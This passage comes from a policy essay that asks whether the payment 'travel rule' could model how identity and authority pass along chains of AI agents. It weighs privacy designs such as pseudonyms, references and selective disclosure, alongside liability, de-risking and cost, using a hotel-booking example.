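Examining the intermediary works best when a service deals with a few companies over a long period. A hotel chain could examine the company behind a travel agent program once, much as bank B examined bank A, and then accept requests from all of that company's agents without examining each sub-agent that exists for three minutes. A family-run hotel has nobody to do this work, so it would probably have to rely on a booking platform to do it.

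A less demanding option is to require intermediaries to disclose when they are acting for someone else. The travel agent program could state in every request whether it was acting for itself or for a customer, and use a different reference for each customer. The hotel could then set limits for each one and block a troublesome guest without cutting off everyone else. Sub-accounts also work well if the service knows what they are for. A dishonest operator could still claim to act only for itself, but it would have to make that claim in a signed request, which the hotel could later use as evidence.

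Much of the evidence against the Estonian platform was behaviour that looked automated, but honest agents behave that way too, so monitoring needs different clues. Ana's assistant, for example, may compare two hundred hotels in a minute at four in the morning. A better sign of hidden resale is a set of requests that could not all serve the person named. Ana cannot sleep in Porto, Lisbon and Oslo on the same night, so if her account makes sixty bookings for one date, the hotel chain has good reason to ask whom they are for.

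A company's purchasing agent might produce the same pattern for innocent reasons, so the service should ask before it blocks anything. A small hotel might see only one of the sixty bookings, so it would need to share information with other hotels, as Anthropic does with other developers, or rely on a platform that sees more of the traffic.

Being cut off is a serious threat to an intermediary such as a bank that has spent months getting a correspondent account, but much less of one to a reseller that can open another account in minutes. Anthropic found that when it banned one account in a reseller's network, a new one replaced it. Closing accounts will therefore achieve little unless opening one requires something hard to produce in bulk, such as a verified company or a deposit.

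A legitimate route can also reduce demand for hidden ones. FATF reports that Nigeria pushed users towards offshore platforms when it effectively barred banks from dealing with crypto service providers between 2021 and 2023. High prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions similarly drive people to shadow APIs. An AI developer or hotel that offers fair terms to disclosed resellers gives resellers less reason to hide, though this will not help with customers it has deliberately excluded.

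These methods may never catch a careful intermediary that slips in one stranger's request a week. The service can still hold the intermediary to its claim. If an operator presents itself as the originator, the hotel's contract can make it pay for every no-show and damaged room, whoever the guest was. That gives the operator a reason to keep track of its customers and name the ones who cause trouble. The contract protects the hotel's money but does not help with a sanctions check.

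## Privacy costs and ways to reduce them

The remedies for hidden intermediaries all require someone to hand over more information about customers. Honest chains also reduce customers' privacy. If every agent in Ana's chain passes on her full details, the hotel and the companies behind the travel agent program and the booking sub-agent all learn who she is. The company behind her assistant already knows, and it may be the only one of the four that Ana chose herself.

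### Five kinds of harm

Ana loses some privacy as soon as companies receive her details, even if none of them misuses the information. The sub-agent can reserve a room without her home address. For many people this disclosure is a minor annoyance, but a woman who has left a violent partner may have good reason to limit how many companies know where she is staying.

Companies can also use the details to link one person's activities. If a travel agent, an online pharmacy and a job site all receive the same identifier for Ana, anybody who obtains their records can match the records to each other. An account number that never changes works just as well for this as her name. Flanagan compares this with the tracking of people across websites, which engineers have spent years trying to limit.

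Stored copies can be stolen, and the risk grows with the number of companies that keep one. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 1% chance of a breach in any year and keeps Ana's details for five years, the minimum for payment records. The chance that a thief gets at least one copy is about 5% if one company has her details and 18% if four do.

A company may use the data for something other than its original purpose. Ana's EUR 200 limit lets the hotel turn down a EUR 260 booking, but the hotel also learns from it what she is willing to pay. A hotel that would have charged her EUR 150 could charge EUR 199 instead, and the booking would pass every check on her limit.

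Finally, some people lack the standard documents used to prove identity. FATF cites a UNICEF estimate that 150 million children under five have not had their births registered, and that more than 50 million others are registered but have no birth certificate. Many of them will reach adulthood without standard papers. FATF's draft guidance accepts other evidence from people in this position, including biometric databases, SIM-card registrations and the location of a customer's phone. They may therefore have to give up more privacy than people with passports.

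Some people have no identity papers, and others have them but don't want to show them. A hotel that accepted agents only when they supplied a verified name would turn away both groups, though they might still be able to book by telephone.

### The Coinbase breach

Coinbase, a large crypto service provider, had customer identity data stolen in a breach that began in December 2024 and affected 69,461 people (The Record, *Nearly 70,000 impacted by Coinbase breach involving $20 million ransom demand*). The stolen data included names, dates of birth, passport photos, bank account numbers, account balances and transaction histories. Weiss and Roberts (2025) report that the breach could cost the company as much as $400 million, or about $5,800 per person affected.

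The criminals bribed overseas customer support workers to share the records. Encrypting data in transit between companies would not have prevented this, because support workers need to read customer records to do their jobs. Tighter limits on how many records each worker could open might have helped.

The stolen records were Coinbase's own records about its customers. The case shows what can happen at the first institution in a chain, which has to hold its customers' details whether or not it sends them to anyone else. It does not show that the travel rule caused the harm, because nobody has reported that the thieves took details that other providers had sent to Coinbase under the rule.

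A more recent breach may have been far larger. In September 2026, a dark web marketplace offered scans of about 153 million driver's licences (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*). IDScan, which checks identities for other businesses, confirmed that somebody had broken into its cloud platform but did not say how many people were affected. If agents' operators pay companies like this to check their users, those companies will hold records on the users of many different agents.

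### What an agent's request can reveal

Grace's payment message has a fixed set of fields, most of them about who she is and where she lives. A payment can still be revealing, for instance if the recipient is a fertility clinic. But the fields don't include her reasons for paying or the alternatives she considered.

An agent often needs some of that context to do its job. Flanagan gives the example of a person who wants a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. An airline learns from an ordinary visit to its website that somebody looked at flights. If her agent passes on the whole instruction, the airline also learns about her health, her budget and her plan to change jobs.

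Human Delegation Provenance and the Agent Identity Protocol would spread this information further, because their tokens carry the person's instruction or the purpose of each delegation. "Hotel for one night" reveals little, but if Ana had asked for "a quiet room near the cancer clinic", the token could reveal something about her health. Because the tokens are signed, those words would be difficult to remove later.

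So the first agent should write a separate, narrower instruction for each task before anybody signs it. The hotel needs to know that Ana wants a quiet room on a particular street, but not why. The assistant could also withhold her price limit. Once the travel agent program has found a room, the assistant could sign an approval for "this room at EUR 185", which the hotel can check without learning that she would have paid EUR 200. This adds a message back to the assistant, but it also makes fraud harder because the approval covers only one price.

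But removing context makes some later checks harder. An investigator who receives only "quiet room, EUR 185" cannot tell whether the booking served Ana's purpose. The assistant's operator would have to keep the original instruction and show it to the investigator if necessary.

### How FATF's guidance protects payment data

FATF's 2026 draft guidance has a chapter on data protection. It keeps the duty to send originator data but sets limits. Banks should send only the data that Recommendation 16 requires, keep it no longer than necessary, correct errors, and tell customers why they process it and who may receive it.

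The draft describes account numbers, official identifiers, addresses and dates of birth as riskier than other data, particularly in combination. These make up most of what Grace's bank has to send besides her name. FATF suggests stronger encryption for these fields, tighter control over who can read them and a log of who did. It also encourages banks to explore privacy-enhancing techniques, which expose less of the data being used, but warns that these cannot replace the other safeguards.

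Sending less data can leave the customer worse off. Respondents to FATF's earlier consultations pointed out that a date of birth helps a bank distinguish a person on a sanctions list from somebody with a similar name. Without it, a bank might delay an innocent customer's payment and ask for more documents.

Payments often go to countries with weaker privacy laws. FATF holds that banks must send the required data whatever the destination, and that a weak law there makes safeguards at the sending end more important. The sending bank can write data-protection terms into its agreement with the receiving bank and keep a record of what it sent, to whom and when. Such an agreement is practical between banks that deal with each other every day, but less so for Ana's assistant, which may deal with a given travel agent program only once.

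### The EU rule and the GDPR

EU law requires these protections. The EU's *Transfer of funds regulation (TFR)* (2023), or Regulation 2023/1113, implements the travel rule, and its Article 25 applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to all personal data that travels with a payment. Payment firms and crypto service providers may use the data only to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. The TFR bans commercial use, so a bank could not use the details in Grace's payment message to sell her travel insurance.

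The two sets of rules can conflict when a European crypto service provider sends a customer's details abroad. The provider should first assess whether the foreign provider can receive and keep the details in line with the GDPR. The regulation acknowledges that the details sometimes cannot be sent lawfully, and it leaves the European Banking Authority to write guidelines on whether the provider should then carry out, suspend, return or refuse the transfer. A customer could therefore be unable to make a payment because data protection law prevents the provider from sending her details.

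The legal basis for processing the data also matters, because the GDPR lets people object to processing based on the public interest but not to processing that a law requires. AFME (2026), a lobby group for large banks in Europe, criticized FATF's draft for relying mainly on the public interest, saying that banks usually process this data because a law obliges them to.

Agents' operators currently have neither basis for sending Ana's name, because no travel rule obliges them to send it. The hotel could probably justify receiving it as part of its contract with her. The company behind the booking sub-agent would find that harder, since it can do its work without her name. AFME also wants FATF to clarify who must inform customers when several institutions exchange their data. This problem would be worse in Ana's chain, because she may never learn that the sub-agent exists.

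### Criticism from data-protection bodies

Europe's data-protection bodies have criticised the EU's wider anti-money-laundering laws for years. In September 2021, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who advises EU lawmakers on privacy, reviewed a package of four proposals, one of which became Regulation 2023/1113. The EDPS welcomed the package's aims but wanted more detail on how firms should match their checks to the risk, according to Harneys' *EDPS opines on European Commission’s AML legislative package* (2021).

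The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, was harsher. In May 2022 it wrote to the Commission, the Council and the Parliament (EDPB, 2022), warning that without amendments the EU's anti-money-laundering proposals would have a "disproportionate negative impact" on people's rights and freedoms (Hearst, 2022). This was the third such letter the Board had made public, according to Vixio (2022).

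The Board's later objections were more specific. EFDPO's *EDPB adopted letter to EU institutions on data sharing for AML/CFT purposes* (2023) describes the Board's serious concerns about amendments that would let private firms share data on suspicious transactions and customer checks with each other. EDPB (2024) then called for stronger safeguards in a proposed law on payment fraud, especially where payment firms share data across borders and may set up dedicated databases.

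Most of this criticism concerns the pooling of customer data. It is weak evidence against the narrower duty to send a name with a payment, since the 2021 package also covered matters such as registers of company owners. But it applies directly to one of the remedies for hidden resale. If small hotels pooled their booking records to find an account with sixty reservations for one night, they would also build a database of where innocent guests stay.

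The Consumer Choice Center (2024), an advocacy group, raised an objection closer to the travel rule in response to FATF's plans to revise Recommendation 16. It argued that recording personal information throughout the payment chain would create risks for the financial system and consumers, and that encryption and tokenisation already gave the industry enough protection. The group is right about the added risk, because every extra copy of the information is another target. Its claim about existing protection is less convincing. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a payment message, but a bank still needs some way to find out who the payer is.

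### Five designs for Ana's booking

The simplest way to carry originator identity is to give everybody Ana's full details, but there are at least four alternatives. The table assumes that in every case her assistant's operator has checked who she is and knows about the booking.

| Design | What the travel agent program and sub-agent learn | What the hotel learns | Who can connect the booking to Ana's name |
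|---|---|---|---|
| Full identity at every hop | Her name, address and date of birth | The same | Every company in the chain |
| Encryption for the hotel only | That the request includes an encrypted record | Her name, address and date of birth | The hotel and the assistant's operator |
| A different pseudonym for each service | A separate pseudonym for each company | A pseudonym that stays the same each time she books there | The assistant's operator, which issues the pseudonyms |
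| A reference to a record at the first hop | A one-time reference, and which operator holds the record | The same, plus her details if the operator grants a request | The assistant's operator and anyone whose request it grants |
| Proof of one attribute | That the request includes a proof | That the guest is 18 or over | The assistant's operator, from its own records; the proof does not lead to her |

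In all five designs, the agents still pass on the dates, the city and the price. Ana may also identify herself later, by paying with a card in her own name or by showing her passport at the desk. Many countries require hotels to register their guests. When she books a hotel, the main gain is often that the companies in the middle never learn who she is. An online shop that never meets its customers could keep their names out of its records too.

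### Full identity, with or without encryption

Passing on the full identity at every hop is the best design for screening and investigation. Each company can check Ana's name against its own list of barred customers, and an investigator can start from any company's records. If one company closes or refuses to cooperate, the others still have the data.

The drawback is that any of them can open the record at any time, for good reasons or bad. SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?*, adapted from an August 2026 talk by the company's founder, describes the result as a "distributed tracking mesh". SpruceID sells digital identity systems, so it has a commercial interest in alternatives, but the description fits. A booking sub-agent that served thousands of assistants would soon have a detailed record of who travels where.

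Encryption could keep her details from the companies in the middle. Anybody can encrypt a record with the hotel's public key, but only the hotel's secret key can decrypt it. The travel agent program and the sub-agent would pass along data they cannot read.

However, the assistant doesn't know which hotel to encrypt for when it first hands over the task, so the travel agent program would have to find a room and report back before the assistant encrypted anything. The assistant would then need to get the hotel's key directly from the hotel. If it accepted a key from the travel agent program, that program could supply its own key, read Ana's details, and encrypt them again for the hotel without the assistant or the hotel noticing.

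With this design, the companies in the middle can no longer screen anyone, which would be a serious problem in payments. Bank B checks Grace's name against sanctions lists, and encryption would hide her name from the bank, just as the old cover payments hid names from American banks. Crypto-asset transfers come closest to this design, because the identity details can travel separately and stay off the public blockchain.

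The loss is smaller for hotel bookings. The travel agent program could not recognise a customer it had barred, but the hotel could still refuse her. An investigator would have to go to the hotel or the assistant's operator. Because the hotel can decrypt the record whenever it likes, encryption does not protect Ana if the record is misused or stolen there.

### A different pseudonym for each service

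The assistant's operator could instead give each service its own pseudonym for Ana. OpenID Connect already supports this for logins. One common method is to hash the service's web domain, the user's account number and a secret together. Each service always gets the same pseudonym for Ana, but two services without the secret cannot work out that their pseudonyms belong to the same person.

This fits token exchange well, because a server issues a new token at each hop anyway and could put a different pseudonym in each "sub" field. The sub-agent could still read the pseudonym meant for the hotel in the token it delivers, unless the server encrypted the token. The design fits a signed chain less well, because every later agent can usually read the entries that travel with the task.

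The hotel could recognise Ana when she returned, apply a limit to her account and refuse her if she had wrecked a room. She could get around the ban by opening a second account with the same operator or switching to another assistant, unless the operators checked for duplicates.

Pseudonyms don't work for sanctions screening because sanctions lists contain names. Febelfin (2026) similarly says that replacing the address in a payment message with a customer reference number makes screening and monitoring less effective.

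Investigators could also no longer compare records across services. Suppose one account books a room at each of sixty small hotels for the same night. Each hotel would see a different pseudonym, so sharing their lists would not reveal the pattern. The assistant's operator could find it in seconds, but only if it looked, and the operator might itself be reselling the rooms.

Pseudonyms can work without a central issuer. In a mailing-list exchange with Dalugoda (2026), Alan Karp suggested that each party use an opaque identifier when it delegates a task. Each agent could then hold the next one responsible without anybody revealing a real identity to the whole chain. If Ana's booking went wrong, the hotel would complain to the sub-agent's operator, which would complain to the travel agent program's operator, which would complain to the assistant's operator. No company would know the whole chain,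 but the complaint would get no further than the first company that failed to answer.

Another participant in the exchange objected that an identifier might keep pointing to the same agent after a new model changed how it behaved. Karp answered that people trust whoever gave the agent its task. That is a good reason to make sure the trail can eventually lead to Ana, even if the hotel sees only a pseudonym.

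### A reference to a record at the first hop

Domestic payments already offer a model for keeping the originator's name at the start of the chain, with the full data available on request within three business days. FATF's draft allows requests from intermediary institutions, beneficiary institutions and competent authorities such as the police. The data might come from a shared database or through an established channel between the institutions.

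The revised standard has a similar arrangement for cash withdrawn abroad with a card. The bank that runs the cash machine can ask the card issuer for the cardholder's name and should get it within three business days. Banks would like to use this approach more widely, at least for a while. The Wolfsberg Group's *Wolfsberg Response to FATF R.16 Consultation* (2026) proposes that where a payment system cannot yet carry all the new data, banks should keep it and supply it on request.

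Ana's booking request would carry a reference number and the address of her assistant's operator. If she left without paying for a broken window, the hotel would send the operator the reference and ask for her name. The operator should create a new reference for each booking. If it reused one, the reference would become a universal pseudonym, and every service that received it could link her activities.

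A three-day deadline is too slow for screening. If a hotel asked for a name on Friday evening, the operator could answer as late as the following Wednesday, after a weekend guest had left. That delay is acceptable for chasing a debt, but a service that must check a name before it acts needs the answer within seconds.

Some payment infrastructures are trying to remove this delay by storing the originator's and recipient's details themselves. The payment message then carries only a token that points to the stored record. In its consultation, FATF (2026) asked how banks could still screen payments, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones under this arrangement.

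The banks' replies were favourable but conditional. AFME sees some advantages, including a single consistent source of information, but wants clear rules on access, security, audits and liability. It warns that a token alone does not make a payment compliant. Febelfin likewise wants banks to be able to get the data "without undue delay" for screening and investigations.

If every bank has to open every record to screen the payment, each one still sees the customer's name. The token then has more modest benefits: fewer companies need to keep permanent copies, and the infrastructure can log who opened a record. Most services that deal with agents have no duty to screen names and would rarely need to open a record, so a reference would protect Ana's privacy much better than it protects a bank customer's.

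It would also give her assistant's operator a lot of power. A dishonest operator could invent a record or refuse every request, and even an honest one might close down. Requests that involve offshore crypto service providers can already take months. If a central store held the records instead, one theft could expose everybody's.

SpruceID proposes that a regulated intermediary, such as a bank, hold the link between an agent and its user and reveal it only under defined conditions, including a legal demand. This would reassure a hotel that had never heard of the agent's operator. SpruceID also warns against letting a government both issue the credentials and run the system that processes them, because the government could then see every transaction.

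### Proof of one attribute

Sometimes a service needs only one fact about a person. Suppose the hotel accepts only guests aged 18 or over. Ana has a digital credential in which a government office or bank has certified her name, address, date of birth and the statement "18 or over". Her assistant can reveal that statement and hide the rest.

One method, known as selective disclosure, works like this:

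1. The issuer adds a different random value to each item in the credential and computes a hash of each pair.
2. The issuer signs the list of hashes and gives Ana the items and random values.
3. Ana's assistant sends the hotel the signed list, the item "18 or over" and that item's random value.
4. The hotel computes the hash again, finds it in the list and checks the issuer's signature.

Without the random values, the hotel's software could work out a date of birth by hashing all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and seeing which one matched.

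The hotel learns nothing about the hidden items, but it sees the signed list. If Ana showed the same list to an online pharmacy, the two businesses could compare the signatures and work out that they had served the same person. The issuer can avoid this by giving her many copies of the credential, each for a single use. Alternatively, her software can generate a new zero-knowledge proof each time, which mathematically convinces the hotel that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

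The infrastructure for such credentials is growing. SpruceID estimates that more than 840 million people are eligible for one, up from about 65 million in 2021, through programmes such as American mobile driver's licences and the EU's digital identity wallets. Many of those people will not have signed up, so eligibility overstates how many hold one. The hotel would also need a list of issuers it trusted and software that could read the credential.

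This design reveals the least about the guest, but it also rules out the most uses of identity. The hotel cannot use proof of age for sanctions screening. If the proof is different each time, the hotel cannot recognise a guest it has barred, and an adult could lend her credential to a teenager unless it was tied to her device. An investigator would later have nothing in the hotel's file to trace. Only the assistant's operator could connect the booking to Ana, and the hotel might not know which operator to ask.

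A proof could in principle cover a harder question, such as whether someone's name is absent from a sanctions list. But banks look for near matches as well as exact ones, the lists keep changing, and a person has to judge the doubtful cases. Supervisors will probably not accept an automatic yes or no soon.

### Rules for opening the record

A service can combine these designs. For Ana's booking, a sensible mixture would be a pseudonym that lets the hotel recognise her, a one-time reference in case something goes wrong, and an encrypted name if the law requires the hotel to register its guests before they arrive. The travel agent program and the sub-agent would need none of her personal details.

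The mixture works only if someone decides in advance who can open the record and why. The payment rules list the institutions and authorities that may ask for the data. No equivalent list exists for agents, so the companies would have to write one into their contracts. The contracts might let the hotel obtain Ana's name for an unpaid bill but not for advertising, and let the police obtain it with a legal order. The operator could log each request and tell Ana about it unless the law forbade that.

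The operator would also have to check that a request was genuine. A stalker could pose as a hotel reporting a broken window to get a guest's name and address. The staff who handled the requests would have the same kind of access as the Coinbase support agents whom criminals bribed.

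## Whether the payment rule works as a template for agents

Copying the travel rule would spare companies that run agents from settling by contract who sends a customer's details and who may ask for them. But it would work only if agents resembled banks in the ways the rule depends on.

### Who has compared agents with the travel rule

Nobody appears to have worked out the comparison in detail. The closest attempt is one line by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*, a survey of security risks for agents that trade and pay. They list "Travel Rule style provenance exchange for agent-to-agent transfers" among the controls they think financial regulation implies. They don't specify which data would travel, who would check it or what a recipient should do if it were missing. The line also concerns transfers of assets, not tasks such as booking a room.

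KPMG advises firms to apply travel-rule processes when agents' payments involve tokenised money, which uses the rule for its existing purpose. StableClarity Network (2026), a small project's website, raises the question of what identity data should accompany agents' transactions.

A better-known idea is "know your agent", modelled on the checks that banks make on new customers. PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) describes a version by Johnny Ayers, who runs the identity company Socure. A business would establish who and what an agent is, confirm what it may do, keep it accountable for each action and monitor its behaviour. This resembles opening a bank account, whereas the travel rule covers payments made afterwards. Otsuka and colleagues point out that checking one agent does not constrain a second agent that the first one hires.

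Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), from a blog by Bank of England staff, describes how authorities could use payments to control agents. They could register agents' wallets, cap agents' spending and stop a dangerous agent by cutting off its access to systems such as Visa and Swift. The proposal does not cover how to pass on the originator's identity either.

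The argument for copying the travel rule therefore has to be put together from its parts. It needs five premises:

1. A service needs to know, or be able to find out, for whom it is acting.
2. At every hop, there is somebody on whom the law can impose a duty to pass on the data.
3. The originator's instruction stays the same along the chain, so data attached at the start still describes the request at the end.
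4. Services can refuse requests without the data at a bearable cost.
5. The benefits of the duty exceed its costs.

### Proof of authority instead of identity

Alan Karp, who has worked on delegation between computer systems for decades, rejects the usual practice of starting with the caller's identity. He edited *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. The report proposes that services ask for proof that a request is authorised instead of asking callers who they are.

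Their reasoning starts with a shared file. Bob has permission to read one of Alice's files and wants Carol to read it too. If the system grants access by identity, Bob must ask Alice to add Carol to a list. If Alice is away, he will probably lend Carol his password, and the log will record her actions as his. If Bob could instead give Carol a narrower permission of her own, the file store would only have to check that each permission in the chain came from somebody who held it. Alice would not need to know Carol. If Carol misused the file, Alice would hold Bob responsible, and Bob would hold Carol responsible.

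Bucci and colleagues compare an agent's identifier to a car's serial number, which the other driver doesn't care about after a collision. An agent may exist for only a few seconds, so what usually matters is the identity of whoever gave it the task, or of a company that supplied it.

This approach works well when the originator owns the thing the agent needs to use. Ana's calendar service mainly needs to confirm that permission to read her calendar came from Ana. But the hotel room belongs to the hotel, so although Ana can authorise her assistant to request it and pay for it, the hotel still decides whether to accept her as a guest. A service can have valid proof of authority and still have a reason to refuse, as when a barred guest authorises a new booking or a person on a sanctions list authorises a payment from his own account.

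In a mailing-list message, Karp (2026) accepts that cancelling a delegation in the middle of a chain takes more information than proof of authority, and he would supply it with opaque identifiers. Donno and colleagues add that a valid record of inherited authority does not authenticate the request that carries it, so the last agent must check both the record and the request.

In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, another early draft that Karp edited, Bucci and Lu want the terms of a delegation to travel with it. Otherwise, the receiving system needs another way to find out what the limits are and which person or organisation set them.

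The first premise therefore holds only in its weaker form. Most services need proof of authority and some way to reach a responsible party later. A few need the originator's name before they act, such as a bank that screens payments, a pharmacy that dispenses controlled drugs or a land registry that records a new owner for a house. A general travel rule for agents would impose the same requirement on services that don't need the name, such as hotels.

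### Duties without licences

Unlike Bank A, the booking sub-agent's operator does not answer to a supervisor. Mao and colleagues observe that no jurisdiction licenses AI agents as financial institutions, and would place the legal duties on the company that operates the infrastructure.

Lawyers disagree about how large the gap is. Clifford Chance's *roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) records the view that the law generally has no recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. GLEIF's view is that existing law can allocate responsibility, but practical evidence of who delegated what is missing. Both could be right. A court can use ordinary contract law to decide after a loss that an operator must pay, but a travel rule would also need a duty that applies before anything goes wrong and an authority that checks compliance.

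Even liability after a loss could be hard to assign. Thomas Hardjono of MIT, as reported by GLEIF, lists five parties to a typical agent payment: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud provider, the start-up that offers the payment service and the bank that holds the account. By default, it is unclear what each owes the others when software starts the payment. Ana's booking has three agents, so it could involve several AI and cloud providers.

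Governments could create the missing duty. They have been imposing a similar one on crypto service providers since 2019, but more than half of the jurisdictions with a crypto travel rule had taken no supervisory or enforcement action under it by 2026. Agents would be harder to supervise because anyone can run one on a laptop, much as anyone can hold crypto-assets in an unhosted wallet. Many companies would also struggle to comply, because an operator cannot reliably pass on data about exchanges it does not see. In a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 24.4% of organisations had full visibility of communications between agents.

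Private rules could cover part of the gap. A card network can write requirements into its contracts with banks and expel banks that break them. A large booking platform could do the same with the agents that use it. The second premise is false for agents in general but can be true within such a scheme, so anyone who wants to copy the travel rule should probably start there.

### Instructions that change on the way

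Grace tells bank A to send $1,500 to Rosa, and every bank in the chain carries out that instruction. Fees may reduce the amount and a conversion may change the currency, but no bank decides who should receive the money. Agents exist partly to make decisions of that kind. Ana's assistant turns "somewhere quiet near my meeting" into a district and a price limit, the travel agent program picks a hotel, and the sub-agent asks for a particular room.

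Merging is the easier case. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the travel rule still applies to each customer's payment even when the payments are settled as a net amount. An agent that combines bookings could likewise keep each guest's limit separate.

Splitting payments is more troublesome. If a duty applied only above EUR 1,000, an agent could divide a EUR 5,000 purchase into a hundred payments of EUR 50 and send each through a different sub-agent. Banks call this structuring and look for it among their own customers' payments. Somebody would have to add up everything that came from one originator to detect it across many unrelated services. That requires a shared identifier, which would reduce originators' privacy.

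Rewriting has no real counterpart in payments. An agent could pass on Ana's name unaltered, as an intermediary bank must, and still attach it to a request that she never made. If the hotel received such a request for a EUR 260 room in Porto, her verified name could do more harm than good, because it would give the hotel a reason to trust the request and bill her.

*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling obligations between agents, treats each handover as a new agreement, signed by the delegating agent and the accepting agent. In one example, an agent hands the search for a supply to a broker agent, which hands the booking to a carrier agent. Each handover has its own signed terms to consult if something goes wrong. An agent's record reflects how well it performed, whom it hired and on what terms.

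This is closer to a builder with subcontractors than to a chain of banks. In Ana's case, it could show which company changed a EUR 200 limit to EUR 260, but it would not by itself identify Ana to the hotel.

The third premise therefore fails as it stands. The limits the originator signed and a reference to her can stay the same along the chain. For everything else, each operator has to answer for the version of the task its agent passed on.

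### What refusal costs

Bucci and Lu want a system to decline any action that it cannot verify as authorised, even when a network outage prevents the check. In payments, a bank can hold Grace's money for a day while it asks for her date of birth, which does her little harm. The serious harm comes when a bank finds a whole class of clients too troublesome and closes their accounts, a practice called de-risking.

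There is good evidence that banks have been withdrawing from correspondent banking. In a 2020 study for the Bank for International Settlements, Rice, von Peter and Boar found that the number of correspondent banking relationships fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew. Banks retreated more from countries with weak governance and weak controls on illicit finance. That is partly what the rules are meant to do, but honest customers in those countries lose access too.

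The evidence about why the network is shrinking is weaker. In *Beyond de-risking*, Pasquet blames the cost and complexity of controlling financial crime, and notes that the network has shrunk even though cross-border payments reached $208 trillion in 2025. Pasquet works for a consultancy that sells help with this problem, and gives no count of closed relationships.

*FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion*, from the British security think tank RUSI, examines what happens when the FATF "greylists" a country, which means placing it under increased monitoring. It focuses on Nigeria and also draws on interviews about several other countries. It describes higher compliance costs, banks cutting back services and people losing access to them. But it reports that there is no consistent quantitative evidence, country by country, of how greylisting affects financial inclusion.

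None of this research isolates the effect of the travel rule. Banks drop clients because of all their financial crime obligations, including customer checks and monitoring, and because some relationships earn too little to cover the cost of meeting them. The figures are therefore a reason for caution about the obligations as a whole, but they don't estimate the cost of requiring a name in a message.

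The warning still applies to agents. If checking a new operator costs more than a hotel earns on a room, the hotel won't study each operator's records. It will accept agents from a few large companies and block the rest. Ana could switch to a large company's assistant, but a start-up with a better assistant might never get its first customers.

Strict rules can also make the data worse. Karp (2026), in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, describes a company that limits a chain to three delegations. The limit works until a partner adds a security step and needs a fourth. In another example, a user with permission to query and update a database wants to give a program she doesn't fully trust permission only to query. If the rules forbid further delegation, she may hand over her own credential instead, and the program can then change the database in her name. Rather than block delegation,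 Karp would ask people not to delegate, let them explain exceptions, and log what they do.

Karp writes about limits on delegation, not missing identity data, but an agent that a website turns away can get around the block in a similar way, by using its user's browser. His remedy depends on most people wanting to follow the rules, which is a reasonable assumption about business partners but much less so about fraudsters.

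A service can sometimes wait instead of refusing. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) describes a system that checks a payment against sanctions and source-of-funds rules before it settles. The payment goes through immediately if it already meets the conditions; otherwise, the system holds money in escrow while the agents resolve what is outstanding. A hotel could similarly hold a room for an hour while Ana confirmed the booking. The fourth premise is reasonable for services that can offer such a fallback, and for rare, high-risk requests. Applying it to all agent traffic would probably repeat the banks' mistake.

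### Whether the benefits exceed the costs

Critics of the existing rules can point to low seizure rates and high compliance costs. In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. In a 2020 article, Ronald Pol called anti-money-laundering policy possibly the world's least effective policy experiment and put its impact on criminal finances below 0.1%. He also calculated that compliance costs were more than a hundred times the criminal funds recovered.

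These numbers probably understate the benefits because they count only the money that authorities recover, not the crimes that the rules deter or the convictions that rely on payment records. Both estimates also depend on the total amount of criminal money, which is a rough guess. Levi, Reuter and Halliday argued in 2018 that evaluators had made little serious attempt to find out whether the rules achieve their goals, and lacked the data to do so. That assessment seems fair. The low recovery rates do not prove that the rules fail, but after more than three decades their supporters still have no good measurement showing that they succeed.

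All these estimates cover anti-money-laundering policy as a whole, and the travel rule's own contribution is even less clear. For agents, the main benefits would instead be fewer disputed bookings, quicker investigations and better ways to exclude abusive customers. Nobody appears to have measured those benefits.

The computing required is easier to estimate. GLEIF considers about 28 million consumer purchases a day in the United States, such as rides and groceries, with four linked credentials to check for each. If the verifier has recent copies of the keys and cancellation records, a check takes about a millisecond, and one server could handle a day's purchases in less than a day. If it has to fetch them each time, a check takes several seconds, and the same purchases need thousands of servers. Recent copies make the system affordable, but they may not show that Ana cancelled her permission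 a minute ago.

Small payments between agents are a harder case. In the 30 days to 29 May 2026, agents made about 3.1 million payments on the Base blockchain using x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request. These payments totaled about $1.2 million, averaging $0.39 each. GLEIF also imagines a million research agents that each make 10,000 tiny payments a day. It estimates that checking four credentials could currently cost about as much as the payment, or more.

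A full identity record also harms privacy, and the harm grows with every company that keeps a copy. The record seems unlikely to be worth all this for a 39-cent request for data, but it may well be for a transfer of somebody's savings. The fifth premise therefore depends almost entirely on which acts the duty covers.

### Agents that make payments

The two kinds of chain meet when an agent makes a payment. If Ana's assistant pays the hotel from her bank account, the bank is a supervised institution that knows her, must pass on her data and can refuse the payment. The payment instruction also does not change once it reaches the bank. The payment rule's premises therefore hold much better here than for agents in general. But the travel rule already covers such a payment, whether Ana or her software gives the instruction, so this case doesn't need a new rule modelled on it.

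Banks cannot use an agent's credentials as a substitute for sending the data the travel rule requires. *Provable Compliance* (2026) points out that an institution with verified identity records must still pass the data on.

Payment law lacks a standard way to prove that Ana authorised this purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates to prove this. According to GLEIF, the protocol allows Ana either to confirm a particular purchase herself or to set rules in advance and let the agent buy something that meets them.

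For the hotel room, the second arrangement would go roughly like this:

1. Ana signs an intent mandate for one room in Lisbon at no more than EUR 200.
2. The agent finds a room at EUR 185, and a cart mandate records the hotel, the room and the price.
3. A payment mandate links the payment to that purchase.
4. The seller or payment company returns a receipt.

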